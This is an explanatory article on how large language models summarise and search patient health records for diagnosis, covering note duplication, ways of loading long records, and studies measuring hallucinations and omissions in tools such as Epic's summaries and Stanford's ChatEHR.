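# Generative AI for reviewing patient health records in diagnosis: evidence and risks

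## What a health record contains and what models are asked to do with it

A health record is the electronic file of a patient's notes, test results, medications, diagnoses and letters, often spread over several institutions. Clinicians read it to find what matters for a decision, a task they call chart review. Hospitals now use large language models, AI systems that generate text in response to text, for part of this work. A doctor can ask such a model what has changed since a patient's last visit, who placed a particular catheter, or which conditions might explain a new symptom. The quality of the answers depends first on the state of the record.

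### The parts of a record

Most of the text in a health record is in notes. Clinicians write one for each encounter, such as an admission history, a progress note for each day in hospital, a clinic note or an account of an operation. Nurses, therapists, social workers and front-desk staff add their own. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, call this arrangement the note paradigm. Because each author writes a separate document for each encounter, the text is organized by date and author. A reader who wants the history of one kidney problem has to piece it together from many notes.

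The problem list, a running list of the patient's current and past conditions, is supposed to make that unnecessary. The physician Lawrence Weed proposed the idea in the 1960s. In practice, nobody is responsible for maintaining the list. *Evaluation of SNOMED CT Grouper Accuracy and Coverage* describes lists that are cluttered, out of date and missing diagnoses. Nair, Bekker and colleagues (2026) report the same worries in *Current state of electronic problems lists in primary care*, and add that decision-support software and new AI tools increasingly depend on these lists. One quality indicator in *Development of Quality Indicators for the Correct Use of Electronic Medical Records* is the share of patients on thyroid medication whose problem list includes a thyroid disease, which suggests the kind of gap clinicians expect to find.

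The medication list shows the drugs a patient takes, and in hospital a separate administration record logs the doses nurses gave. Laboratory results are recorded as dated numbers, and imaging results are described in a radiologist's written report. Records from other institutions may exist only as scanned documents. Trang (2026), in *Why some hospitals are making their own ChatGPTs for patient records*, describes how Srinath Adusumalli, a cardiologist at Penn Medicine, prepares for 30-minute appointments. The day before, he clicks through separate tabs for past visits, laboratory tests and imaging, and through scanned documents from other hospitals.

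Clinical notes are also used for teaching, legal investigation and payment, as well as care (*Quality of outpatient clinical notes*). *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* (Chen, Leung and Bajra, 2026) traces how notes changed from a clinician's own tool for reasoning into a document shaped by administrative, regulatory and financial demands. US hospitals can earn more for a stay when the notes document accompanying illnesses, so *Improving healthcare value* advises addiction specialists to name every diagnosis they identify, evaluate and address. An oncology clinician quoted in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* said more bluntly, "list everything, just to be able to bill". A language model receives text written for the insurer along with the rest of the notes, without any label to distinguish it.

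### Why review is hard

Records have also become longer and more repetitive, a trend usually called note bloat. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick et al., 2021) measured it in 2.7 million notes from one academic medical center in Oregon. The median note grew 60%, from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. By 2018, 59% of the words in a typical note matched the same author's previous note on that patient, up from 48%. Note writers typed only 29% of the text themselves, while 56% came from templates and 15% was copied.

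Steinkamp's team studied 104 million notes on nearly two million patients, written by every kind of author across the Penn Medicine health system from 2015 to 2020. They marked text as duplicate if a run of ten words had already appeared in the patient's record, and half of all the text was duplicate by this measure. A little under half of the duplicate text came from a different author's note. The average record held 16,826 words, but the median was 4,285, because a minority of very long records pulls the average up.

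Pasting text from an earlier note into a new one, known as copy-forward, keeps important facts visible when few readers have time to look further back, so Steinkamp and colleagues do not blame the duplication on careless authors. Short notes, by contrast, scatter information. A telephone note holds 42 new words on average, so a reader must open about twelve to gather 500. A ban on copying would probably scatter information even more widely.

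Copying text from earlier notes can also copy their mistakes. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, checked the copied passages in 173 notes that trainee doctors in an intensive care unit wrote in 2022 against orders, results and administration records. They found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one. One note contained the words "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had had two X-rays in the previous 24 hours. A single reviewer made these judgements, and 61% of the errors were omissions, so the share of notes containing a false statement may be lower than 86%. Copied text made up 42% of the text in trainees' notes in 2017 and 56% in 2022.

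In 2021 the US government stopped requiring several standard parts of the note, such as the physical examination, for choosing a billing level. According to *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes*, large studies found only small reductions in the time physicians spend in the record after this change.

Physicians spent an average of 5 minutes and 22 seconds per patient on chart review, a third of all their time in the record, according to Rapaport's report on the study in *Physician's Weekly*. This commonly cited figure comes from 2018 software logs covering about 100 million encounters with 155,000 US physicians. The researchers worked for Cerner, which sells record software, as Fierce Healthcare noted. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* reports 1.1 hours of chart review for every eight hours of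 scheduled patient time. Complex charts can take much longer. In *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views*, 29 physicians reviewed such charts in 24 minutes on average, and the longest review took almost 57 minutes.

### The burden of diagnostic error

A fact that nobody finds in time can mean a missed diagnosis. Papers on medical AI often open with a figure for the harm caused by diagnostic error. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) opens with the figure that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables 795,000 people in the United States each year.

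Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) estimated this number in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* rather than counting individual patients. They first estimated how many Americans develop each of 15 dangerous diseases (five vascular, five infectious, five cancers) in a year. They multiplied that by the share of cases that clinicians miss or diagnose late, and separately by the share that end in death or permanent disability as a result. For stroke, 952,000 cases and an error rate of 17.5% give about 166,000 missed or late diagnoses. Applying the serious-harm rate of 9.8% to the same 952,000 cases gives about 94,000 people harmed.

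The total came to 603,000 after an allowance for other vascular events, infections and cancers. Earlier clinical studies had attributed 75.8% of serious harms to these three categories, so the team divided 603,000 by 0.758 to estimate 795,000 serious harms overall, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. They split this estimate into 371,000 deaths and 424,000 disabilities.

The least reliable input is the estimate of harm per error. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, an editorial in the same journal, note that this estimate rests on 374 harms from five studies. Two of those studies asked physicians to recall errors, and the physicians probably recalled the more serious ones. The editorialists also question the assumption that missing a secondary diagnosis does as much harm as missing the main one. Counting only main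 diagnoses lowers the total to 549,000, which they think is closer to the truth. They also prefer to say that errors contributed to these harms rather than caused them.

About half a million a year therefore seems the safer figure, though it is still very large. It includes missed diagnoses from all causes. A doctor can miss a stroke even with a perfect record on the screen, and no one has worked out what share of the total a better reading of the record would prevent.

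*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports errors in 52 of 347 patients (15%), with major harm in five. In a single-center study described by BMJ Group (2024), researchers estimated one harmful error for every 14 general-medicine inpatients.

### How a language model writes a summary, and how it goes wrong

A language model produces a summary by continuing a text. The software joins an instruction, such as "summarise this patient's history for a cardiologist", to text from the record and gives both to the model. The model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete.

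Training has made the probable continuation usually accurate, but the finished sentences are not checked against the record unless developers add a separate step to do so. The model produces correct and wrong doses through the same calculation, in equally fluent prose. Amoei and colleagues also note that accuracy can shift when the same clinical information is reordered, and that repeated runs on identical input can give different answers.

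In an invented example, a 68-year-old man comes to a clinic short of breath. According to his record, he takes 5 mg of apixaban, a blood thinner, twice a day for an irregular heartbeat. A scan in March showed a small lump in his lung, and the radiologist advised another scan after three months, but nobody arranged it. A model summarizes the record as follows: "Takes apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily for an irregular heartbeat. Had a stroke in 2019."

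The record contains nothing about a stroke, so that claim is a hallucination, meaning a claim with no support in the record. The dose is an inaccuracy because it contradicts the record. Both count as unsupported claims. The lump is an omission, meaning clinically important information that is in the record but not in the summary.

Published studies use these words more loosely. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) collected comments from ten physicians on summaries by a tool from Epic, a large US vendor of record software. The physicians tried the tool, which ran on the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, in August and September 2024. One summary described a patient's aortic valve narrowing as "moderate" when the cardiologist had called it "severe". The study calls this a hallucination, but strictly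 it is an inaccuracy, because the record gives the true severity.

The physicians complained far more often about missing information than invented information. Omissions are also harder to notice, because a doctor can search the record for the stroke and find nothing, but nothing in the summary prompts anyone to search for the lump.

All of these terms describe how well a summary matches the record, even if the record is wrong about the patient. If the man's doctor changed his dose last week and nobody recorded it, a summary with the old dose still counts as correct.

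### Three tasks with different risks

Finding a fact is the easiest task to check. If a clinician asks for the latest kidney test and the answer links to the result, confirming it takes seconds. A negative answer, such as "No previous stroke on record", is harder to check because there is no passage to link to, so the clinician has to search the whole file.

Summarising a history involves choosing what to leave out, and the right choice depends on the reader. The tool that Kahl and colleagues studied used one fixed instruction for every department, which they think explains some of the omissions, because emergency physicians and primary care doctors look for different things. One physician complained that a summary listed bunions and chicken pox, which had no bearing on the patient's colonoscopy. Another summary left out that the patient was being evaluated for a kidney transplant, although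 one of the source notes mentioned it. Links to the source notes help readers check the claims in a summary but do little to help them notice omissions.

Proposing diagnoses goes beyond the record. The model produces a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings, usually in order of likelihood. The right answer may depend on a test nobody has ordered or a question nobody has asked, so a doctor cannot confirm it by reading the record. A wrong suggestion may lead to the wrong treatment, and a plausible one may lead doctors to stop looking for the cause too early. Errors from the other tasks also carry over. If a summary of the 68-year-old man's record leaves out the lump, a differential diagnosis based on that summary may well leave out lung cancer.

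*Testing and evaluation of generative large language models* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 196 studies from January 2023 to November 2024 that tested generative models on real records. Clinical decision support, a broader category than diagnosis, accounted for 62.2% of the studies, but summarising accounted for only 5.6%. The most commonly tested models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both now several generations old.

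### Tools in use

Hospitals' tools nonetheless mostly summarise records and find facts in them. Some come with the record software. In January 2026 Epic told Trang that clinicians were using its patient summaries more than 16 million times a month. Hospitals build others themselves. Stanford Health Care's ChatEHR, a chat tool connected to the hospital's Epic records, had 1,450 users by mid-January, out of roughly 7,000 eligible clinicians. About 70 clinicians at Penn Medicine were testing a similar tool, Chart Hero. Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels was using its own system, and teams at Duke Health and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia were still developing theirs.

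Nigam Shah, Stanford's chief data scientist, argues that vendors will not build the local functions his hospital wants, such as identifying surgical patients whose care an internist should share. Three full-time employees built the ChatEHR prototype in about four months, but they worked within a 900-person IT department. Ashley Beecy, chief AI officer at the California hospital group Sutter Health, points to the engineering and upkeep such tools require and expects chat to become a standard part of record software.

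Since September 1, 2026, hospitals have also been able to connect Epic records to ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI's product for hospitals. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced the link, with UCSF Health as pilot partner. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026), Epic said the link uses its freely available interfaces for exchanging health data.

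Clinicians sign in with their own Epic accounts and can query only the records they have permission to see. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, the plugin cannot change a record or place an order, and clinicians remain responsible for reviewing the underlying record. OpenAI had physicians rate responses across 27 uses, from pre-visit summaries to diagnostic guidance, so a single product now covers all three tasks. The physicians judged 99.1% of the responses safe, though a safe response can still be incomplete. The lowest score, 97.9%, was for reviewing medication history and safety.

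## Choosing which parts of the record the model reads

Before a model can answer a question about a patient, software has to select the text it receives. The model's context window, measured in tokens, limits how much text it can take in at once. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, takes a million tokens, which is plenty for most patients, since the average record at Penn Medicine held under 17,000 words. But clinicians rarely need help with short records. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stanford's ChatEHR has to handle records of up to 20 million tokens.

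### Four ways to load a record

The simplest method is to send the model the whole record in date order, along with the clinician's question, in one request. This is the most complete method if the record fits in the model's context window, because no selection step can drop a relevant note. It is also expensive, since providers charge by the token and a follow-up question may mean paying for the whole record again.

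If the record is too long for one request, the software can split it into chunks, ask the model the same question about each chunk, and merge the partial answers in another request. The model still receives every page, and the chunk requests can run at the same time, so the clinician doesn't wait much longer. But the merging step uses only the partial answers, which can leave out important details. Suppose a 2019 note lists a penicillin allergy and a 2024 note records that an allergist ruled it out. If the notes fall into different chunks, the partial answers may include the allergy but not the correction.

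Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, avoided some of this by working through the batches in sequence and giving Gemini 2.5 Pro its earlier answers with each new batch, so that it could update them. This is slower because each batch has to wait for the one before.

Retrieval means searching the record for passages that seem relevant and giving the model only those. AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, built a fairly typical version. Their software cuts the notes into passages of 512 tokens and searches them twice. One search matches words, and the other compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that "heart attack" can match "myocardial infarction". The software gives each passage a score of 1/(k + rank)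 for each search, where k is a constant, and adds the two scores. A passage ranked fairly high in both searches can therefore outscore one ranked first in only one of them. Another model then reranks the highest-scoring passages, and the software puts those it selects back in date order.

Fifteen such passages come to under 8,000 tokens, so retrieval takes little time or computation once the software has indexed the record. But the model never receives what the search misses. For example, a search based on a question about why a patient is tired may miss an abnormal thyroid result, because the two may share no words and little obvious meaning.

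The last option is to give the model a fixed set of notes, such as those from the past year. This costs little to run and needs no search, but it leaves out anything older than the cutoff, however important. It may be enough for a narrow task. In a 2024 pilot at a Stanford ear, nose and throat clinic, a model summarized one year of notes for each of 29 new referrals, and reviewers judged two-thirds of the summaries usable.

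### How ChatEHR loads a record

ChatEHR lets the clinician select parts of the record and splits the text where necessary. The clinician opens it inside the record software and uses a menu to choose a time range and sources, such as notes, laboratory results, medication orders and records from other institutions. The software then collects the data, mostly in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format that stores each test result or medication order as a separate labeled entry. Some content, including referral records and information about organ transplants, comes in other formats, and ChatEHR processes it as is.

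Next, the software counts the tokens and picks a model suited to that number. If the text exceeds the model's context window, the software splits it into chunks, processes them in parallel and combines the responses.

Shah and colleagues report about 23,000 sessions in the first three months after the general launch in September 2025. More than 13,000 responses arrived in under 20 seconds, including the time to assemble the record. Large records took up to 50 seconds, at least two-thirds of which was spent assembling the record, so a faster model would not have helped much. The average query cost $0.16, and the models cost about $1,500 a month.

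A third of sessions used every available type of data. In the rest, the clinician left something out, which is sensible if the question is about last week's laboratory results. But the completeness of an answer depends partly on what the clinician selects from a menu before asking the question. Shah's team lists selecting the right data among the skills users have to learn.

### What a 120,000-token limit would leave out

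About 8,000 of ChatEHR's queries, or 35%, involved fewer than 120,000 tokens, which is close to the 128,000-token window of GPT-4o, a widely used model from 2024. A tool with a 120,000-token limit would have had to cut, split or search the record for the other 65% of queries.

Data from Cahoon and colleagues suggest that a limit of 120,000 tokens would cut about 74% of the text from an average patient's record. They used all the notes of 1,000 randomly chosen patients at Stanford's hospitals, 435,797 notes in total. The figures imply about 466,000 tokens per patient, or roughly 1,070 per note, so the limit has room for about 112 of the average patient's 436 notes. Software that keeps the newest notes would drop the other 324. A minority of very long records probably pulls these averages up. Many patients would lose nothing, while a 20-million-token record would lose more than 99%.

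Suppose the invented 68-year-old man whose March scan showed a small lump in his lung has a record of average size, and that he spent three weeks in hospital in the summer after a fall. Doctors, nurses and therapists wrote 120 notes about that stay, enough to reach the limit on what the model can read. If a cardiologist asks for a summary in September, it will describe the fall in detail but leave out the lump.

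Loading this man's whole record of 466,000 tokens would avoid the problem. It would cost about $0.35 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and $4.66 with GPT-6 Astra, at the list prices that Cahoon's team collected in September 2026.

### Why longer records produce worse answers

Even when the whole record fits in the model's input, accuracy tends to fall as the record gets longer. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) gave complete records, with no retrieval, to models running on local hardware. They asked 1,664 questions about 183 patients undergoing breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment, and sorted the results into four equal groups by record length. From the shortest group to the longest, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B fell from 96.4% to 93.8%, and that of Qwen3-30B from 96.3% to 94.7%. The accuracy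 of Poro-2-70B, a Finnish-language model, fell from 92.6% to 6.2% because the longest records exceeded the length it supports.

The small declines are encouraging, but the longest record had only 26,739 tokens, less than a quarter of the 120,000-token limit. The groups also differed in their patients and questions, so length may not explain all of the change. Poro-2's sharp drop in performance is a more practical concern, since a hospital could easily install a model that performs well on short test records but fails on the longer records of its sickest patients.

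AlMannaa's team isolated the effect of extra text more cleanly by giving models either all of a patient's notes, which averaged only 9,000 tokens, or just the notes known to contain the answer. On questions that drew on several hospital stays, QwQ-32B, an open model, scored 75.5 out of 100 for correctness with all the notes and 82.0 with just the relevant ones, as graded by another language model.

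Models can miss relevant information in a long record partly because of attention, the step in which a model gives every earlier token a weight when it calculates the next one. The weights add up to one, so the relevant sentence shares that total with hundreds of thousands of other tokens. Models also tend to rely more on text near the beginning and end of the input, an effect researchers call "lost in the middle". This is perhaps because instructions and the most useful context usually appear in those places in their training data.

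In a record arranged by date, the middle is everything between the first visits and the latest ones. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (Basu, 2026) gives the example of a drug that a doctor stopped two years ago. In tests on MedAlign, a collection of clinicians' instructions paired with real records, recall for material in the middle was only 6.7% when the model had the full text. A plain word search did no better, at 3.3%. Selecting text to fit the question reached 25.3% across all positions, which is still poor. These figures are very uncertain (the range for the 6.7% figure is 0 to 17%), so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

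*ObGynLongBench* (September 2026), a benchmark of decisions in obstetrics and gynecology, still found that accuracy fell steadily as the records grew longer, and that the models' explanations used less of the decisive evidence. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (October 2026) concludes from earlier benchmarks that a larger context window does not by itself solve the problem.

### Why models lose the order of events

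Clinical notes are a poor source of chronology. Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) point out in *CliniCIRCA* that a single discharge summary may repeat events, describe them out of order and date them only by phrases like "two days after surgery". Copying text from earlier notes makes this worse by putting old sentences under new dates. A model then has to work out whether "started antibiotics yesterday" means the day before the new note or the day before the sentence was first written.

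Zhang's team asked 11 models to list and date every event in 52 discharge summaries, which averaged 1,774 words. All 11 scored lower on dating events than on finding them or preserving their meaning. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced 15,891 dated events. After clinicians reviewed them, the team corrected 629 errors of all kinds, equal to 4% of the events, or about 12 errors per summary. These errors occurred even though the summaries fit easily into any current context window.

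Models in the Finnish study also had trouble with questions about the order of events. They were least reliable on whether a patient had received drug treatment before surgery, where accuracy ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% depending on the model. At Stanford, ChatEHR's summaries averaged 2.33 unsupported claims each. The team reviewed errors from the pilot by hand and found that mistakes in the order of events were among the main types.

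Retrieval can add to the confusion by removing the text that connects two events. *Zero-Shot Large Language Models for Long Clinical Text Summarization with Temporal Reasoning* (Kruse, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between loading the whole record, which risks the model missing information in the middle, and retrieving chunks, which risks breaking the links in time between events. AlMannaa's results are consistent with this. On 41 questions about sequence or change, in records of more than 8,000 tokens, the full notes gave the better answer 22 times and retrieval 15 times, a small difference. On 47 questions about matters such as a patient's mental state or discharge instructions, retrieval was clearly better, by 62% to 28%. The two methods tied on specific facts. The models tested were from the Qwen2.5 family, which is now several generations old.

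Chunks can also separate items that belong together. In *ESL-Bench* (2026), which uses synthetic records, a retrieval system mixed up the two numbers in a blood pressure reading because the chunk boundaries had split related fields. GPT-5.2, which had tools to query the data, still used the wrong period when asked for a patient's average resting heart rate in the 14 days before an event.

One easy precaution is to put retrieved passages back in their original order, as AlMannaa's software does. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025) found that this simple method matched or beat more elaborate ones, though on general text rather than health records.

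### Better retrieval for long records

*EHR-RAG* (Cao, Chen and Guo, 2026) tested whether a search designed for health records does better than a standard one. It used structured records, which contain dated codes and values but no written notes. GPT-5 had to predict whether a patient would stay in hospital for at least seven days, return within 30 days or receive a new diagnosis of heart attack, and how severe any anemia would be.

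The comparison methods gave the model either the latest 1,000 events or ten retrieved chunks of 100 events each. EHR-RAG handles laboratory values separately and supplies the last five values of each relevant measurement, because text search is bad at comparing numbers. For other events it searches in up to three rounds, and after each round the model identifies information that is still missing. It also searches once for evidence that the outcome will occur and once for evidence that it won't, and the model weighs the two.

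The scores below are macro-F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100. F1 balances false alarms against missed cases, and macro-F1 averages it over the possible outcomes, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one.

| Prediction | Latest 1,000 events | Standard retrieval | EHR-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long hospital stay | 66.5 | 64.8 | 70.2 |
| Return within 30 days | 44.4 | 43.4 | 60.9 |
| Heart attack | 58.0 | 59.8 | 76.3 |
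| Anemia | 28.4 | 20.4 | 44.1 |

EHR-RAG beat the strongest alternative on each task by an average of 10.76 points. Standard retrieval did worse than keeping the latest events on three of the four tasks, and on two of them, return within 30 days and anemia, it also did worse than picking chunks at random. Cao and colleagues suggest that searching by similarity alone can miss critical recent evidence.

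Their own method has a less obvious gap. A quarter of each passage's score depends on its date, and the formula is meant to favor the beginning and end of the record over the middle. The date score is the larger of e^(−a/180) and e^(−b/3650), where a is the number of days before the prediction and b is the number of days since the record began. In a ten-year record, events about six months old therefore get the lowest date score, and the scan in the invented example is roughly that old by September. The method can still retrieve such a passage if it closely matches the question. The experiment tested predictions, so it doesn't show how well the method would answer a doctor's question about the past.

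### Removing duplicate text

Since about half the text in a typical record system is duplicated, another option is to shrink the record before loading it. Cahoon's team built a program called TRACE to do this. Epic's database logs which templates and earlier notes an author drew on, but not which words came from them. TRACE compares each source with the finished note and marks matching stretches of at least 50 characters. It then deletes template text and keeps only the first occurrence of copied text. It also looks for repeats not recorded in the log, and treats a passage as a template if it appears in the records of more than five patients.

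In the sample of 1,000 patients, TRACE removed 47.3% of the text. This would shrink the average record from 466,000 tokens to about 245,000, so a 120,000-token limit would cover nearly half of it instead of a quarter. The team projects that a hospital of Stanford's size would save between $1 million and $13.6 million over three years, depending on the model. The estimate assumes one query per patient encounter and that every query loads the full record.

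Accuracy barely changed when Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted facts from the shortened notes of liver transplant and obstetric patients. Average F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.004 in one group and fell by 0.009 in the other. However, TRACE had removed only 24% and 31% of the text in those groups, so the test is weaker evidence about the effect of removing nearly half. Shorter notes cost less to process, but these results give little reason to expect them to produce better answers.

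Deleting text can also remove useful information. Two physicians reviewed samples of the removed text and judged that the note's author, rather than a template, had written between 0.3% and 6.6% of it. Cahoon and colleagues warn that the program may also remove repeated but clinically relevant findings, such as parts of a physical examination. If the program keeps only the first copy of "wound clean and dry", the text given to the model won't show that a nurse found the same thing on each of the next five days.

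### When "no history of" means "not loaded"

These omissions may not be visible in the answer. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient has ever had a blood clot, but the software has loaded only the past 12 months of the record. The model may well answer "No history of blood clots", even though the patient had one in 2017. The doctor would see the same sentence if the model had received the whole record and the patient had never had a clot. Unless the software gives the model a list of what it left out, the model cannot mention the missing notes.

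ChatEHR's standing instructions direct the model to explain when the loaded text does not answer the question, saying that the information is absent or "might not be captured within the time horizon selected". The chat window also displays the clinician's menu choices. Both measures help when the clinician chose too short a period, but they help less when the model overlooked a note that was loaded, because the model may then answer without reporting a gap. Retrieval tools need a different warning, since they can skip most of a record without any choice by the user. In one audit, Epic's summary tool used 5.8% of the notes.

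A text-based system cannot read a scanned document until other software has converted the image into text. This gap is easy to overlook because a doctor who sees a scanned letter from another hospital on the screen may reasonably assume that the model has it too. When Stanford added records from other institutions to ChatEHR, users immediately expected scanned documents as well.

Those outside records reach ChatEHR through a health information exchange, a network that hospitals use to share data, and more than half of sessions included them. In one case from the pilot, pathologists had run almost 70 stains on a lymph node biopsy without identifying the type of cancer. ChatEHR found that another institution had earlier diagnosed a rare form of squamous cell carcinoma. That led the pathologists to consult a skin specialist, and they reached a definite diagnosis. If the user had left outside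 records unticked in the menu, ChatEHR would probably have found nothing when asked the same question.

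## Measuring how often summaries are wrong

Bodanki and colleagues audited Epic's summary tool, Inpatient Insights, in a seven-hospital health system. They found that it used 5.8% of the notes, and they also measured how often its summaries were wrong. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), a blog post about their preprint, gives the main figures. The error rate is much higher than in most other studies, partly because each team counts errors differently.

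### The audit of Epic's inpatient tool

The audit covered 706 summaries from 445 hospital encounters. The team built an automated detector that splits a summary into claims, or single checkable statements, and flags those it classifies as hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared its results with physicians' judgements on another five, and ran it on the remaining 671. The detector flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 claims in these summaries.

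That is about 60 claims per summary, so an average summary would contain roughly seven flagged claims. Yesil Science calls these claims fabricated, which goes too far, because the detector may have flagged a claim for a problem other than fabrication.

The detector also makes mistakes. It disagreed with physicians on nine of the 295 claims in the five validation summaries, an agreement rate of 96.95%. Nine is a large number relative to the roughly 35 claims the detector would have flagged at its usual rate. If all nine were false alarms, and the same pattern held elsewhere, the true figure would be nearer five errors per summary. If all nine were errors the detector missed, it would be about nine per summary. Five summaries are also too few to show how well the detector handles unusual patients.

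Yesil Science calls the tool's use of so few notes cherry-picking, but some of this is probably by design. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes Inpatient Insights as a tool that analyzes recent patient data and highlights important updates, so Epic may never have meant it to load ten-year-old clinic notes. Much of the unused text is probably also duplicate. Still, a doctor would be badly mistaken to treat the output as a summary of the whole record.

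Bodanki's team also compared 385 pairs of summaries in which the tool had generated the second to replace the first. Only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning, including the 32.7% with identical wording. In the remaining 239 pairs, the content changed. Both versions can be accurate, since one may mention a fact that the other leaves out. But a doctor who has checked one summary can't assume that the next one will match it, and two colleagues looking after the same patient may read different accounts.

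In the team's survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, 46.1% said they used it frequently and 45.3% expected it to make them more efficient. The survey also found that 45.9% felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification, which seems worryingly high given about seven flagged claims per summary. Yesil Science interprets the same figure as a sign of distrust.

### ChatEHR in routine use

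Stanford's figures for ChatEHR are lower. Shah and colleagues sampled 10% of conversations from September 9 to December 1, 2025, the first months of general use, and found 719 summaries. These contained an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies each, or 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. The July 2025 pilot had a similar average of 2.49 across 447 summaries.

Errors were unevenly spread across the 719 summaries. Half had at most one unsupported claim, so the other half must have averaged around four. A clinician could use the tool several times without seeing an error and then receive a summary with half a dozen.

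Shah and colleagues also used a language model to find the errors. Their software cuts each summary into overlapping pieces of 500 characters and, for each piece, finds up to 200 similar passages in the patient's record. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checks whether those passages support every clinically relevant fact in the piece and gives a reason in one or two sentences. A further step sorts the problems into hallucinations and inaccuracies.

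The team reviewed errors from the pilot by hand and found a few recurring kinds besides mistakes in the order of events. Some summaries confused numbers, such as laboratory values or vital signs. Others attributed an action to the wrong person, or misread the overall plan of care, for example by presenting tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem. In most of these cases, the correct facts were in the record but the summary connected them wrongly. That fits the counts, in which inaccuracies outnumbered hallucinations by more than two to one.

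Users' ratings would have been a poor substitute for this analysis. Only about 5% of users gave feedback, and two-thirds of it was positive.

### Counting what is missing

Neither detector can find omissions, because both start from the text of the summary. The ten physicians in the study by Kahl and colleagues, by contrast, could comment on anything they noticed. They rated 208 summaries and commented on 147. They mentioned missing information 46 times, and hallucinations or other erroneous statements only five times.

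Dividing by 147 gives 31% and 3%, but these are not error rates, because the physicians wrote down what they noticed and did not check every statement against the record. The true figures may well be higher. Some summaries that physicians marked as good also received critical comments, so a positive rating did not rule out an error.

The tool that Kahl and colleagues studied is also outdated. Its 2023 model had a context window of only 8,192 tokens, including the summary, and 27 comments concerned this limit. One physician complained that it had restricted the summary to two notes. A larger context window should prevent omissions caused by this limit, but not ones like the missing kidney transplant evaluation, which was in a note the tool had loaded.

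To count omissions properly, reviewers first have to agree on what a summary should contain. When NYU Langone Health worked with Epic on a tool to summarise hospital stays, its team searched the literature for a definition of a good summary and found no consensus, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The team spent the first weeks of the project discussing the question among themselves.

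### How often clinicians make the same errors

A model's error rate is more informative when compared with the error rate of the people who would otherwise write the summary. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) made this comparison at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The researchers randomly selected 100 hospital stays of three to six days from 2019 to 2022. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the narrative part of each discharge summary from the patient's notes. In a July 2024 analysis, 22 physicians reviewed the model's version and the physician's original version without knowing which was which.

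The model's summaries had an average of 2.91 errors each, compared with 1.82 in the physicians' summaries. Most of the gap came from omissions, which averaged 1.75 per summary for the model and 0.86 for the physicians. The model also made more inaccurate statements (0.93 compared with 0.65). Hallucinations were about equally common, at 0.23 for the model and 0.31 for the physicians. Some of the physicians' statements that were counted as hallucinations may have been true, because the doctor who writes a discharge summary can know things that aren't in the notes.

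The reviewers nonetheless rated the two sets about equally for overall quality. They found the model's summaries more concise and coherent but less comprehensive.

Another UCSF study, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), gave an earlier version of GPT-4, from June 2023, a simpler task. For each of 100 emergency visits, the model summarized a single doctor's note, typically about 800 words long. Two trainee emergency physicians checked each summary against the note. A third of GPT-4's summaries had no errors, while 10% contained inaccuracies, 42% hallucinations and 47% omissions. Only 10% of the summaries from GPT-3.5, an older model, had no errors. The study did not assess summaries written by clinicians.

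The 42% is probably higher than GPT-4's hallucination rate would be in a hospital. Removing identifying details from the notes to protect patients' privacy sometimes removed clinical words too. GPT-4 filled some of the gaps with guesses, although it had been instructed not to add anything that wasn't in the note. These guesses accounted for 15 of the 48 hallucinations the reviewers described. Another 11 were details of specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged, and seven were warnings about when to return to the emergency department.

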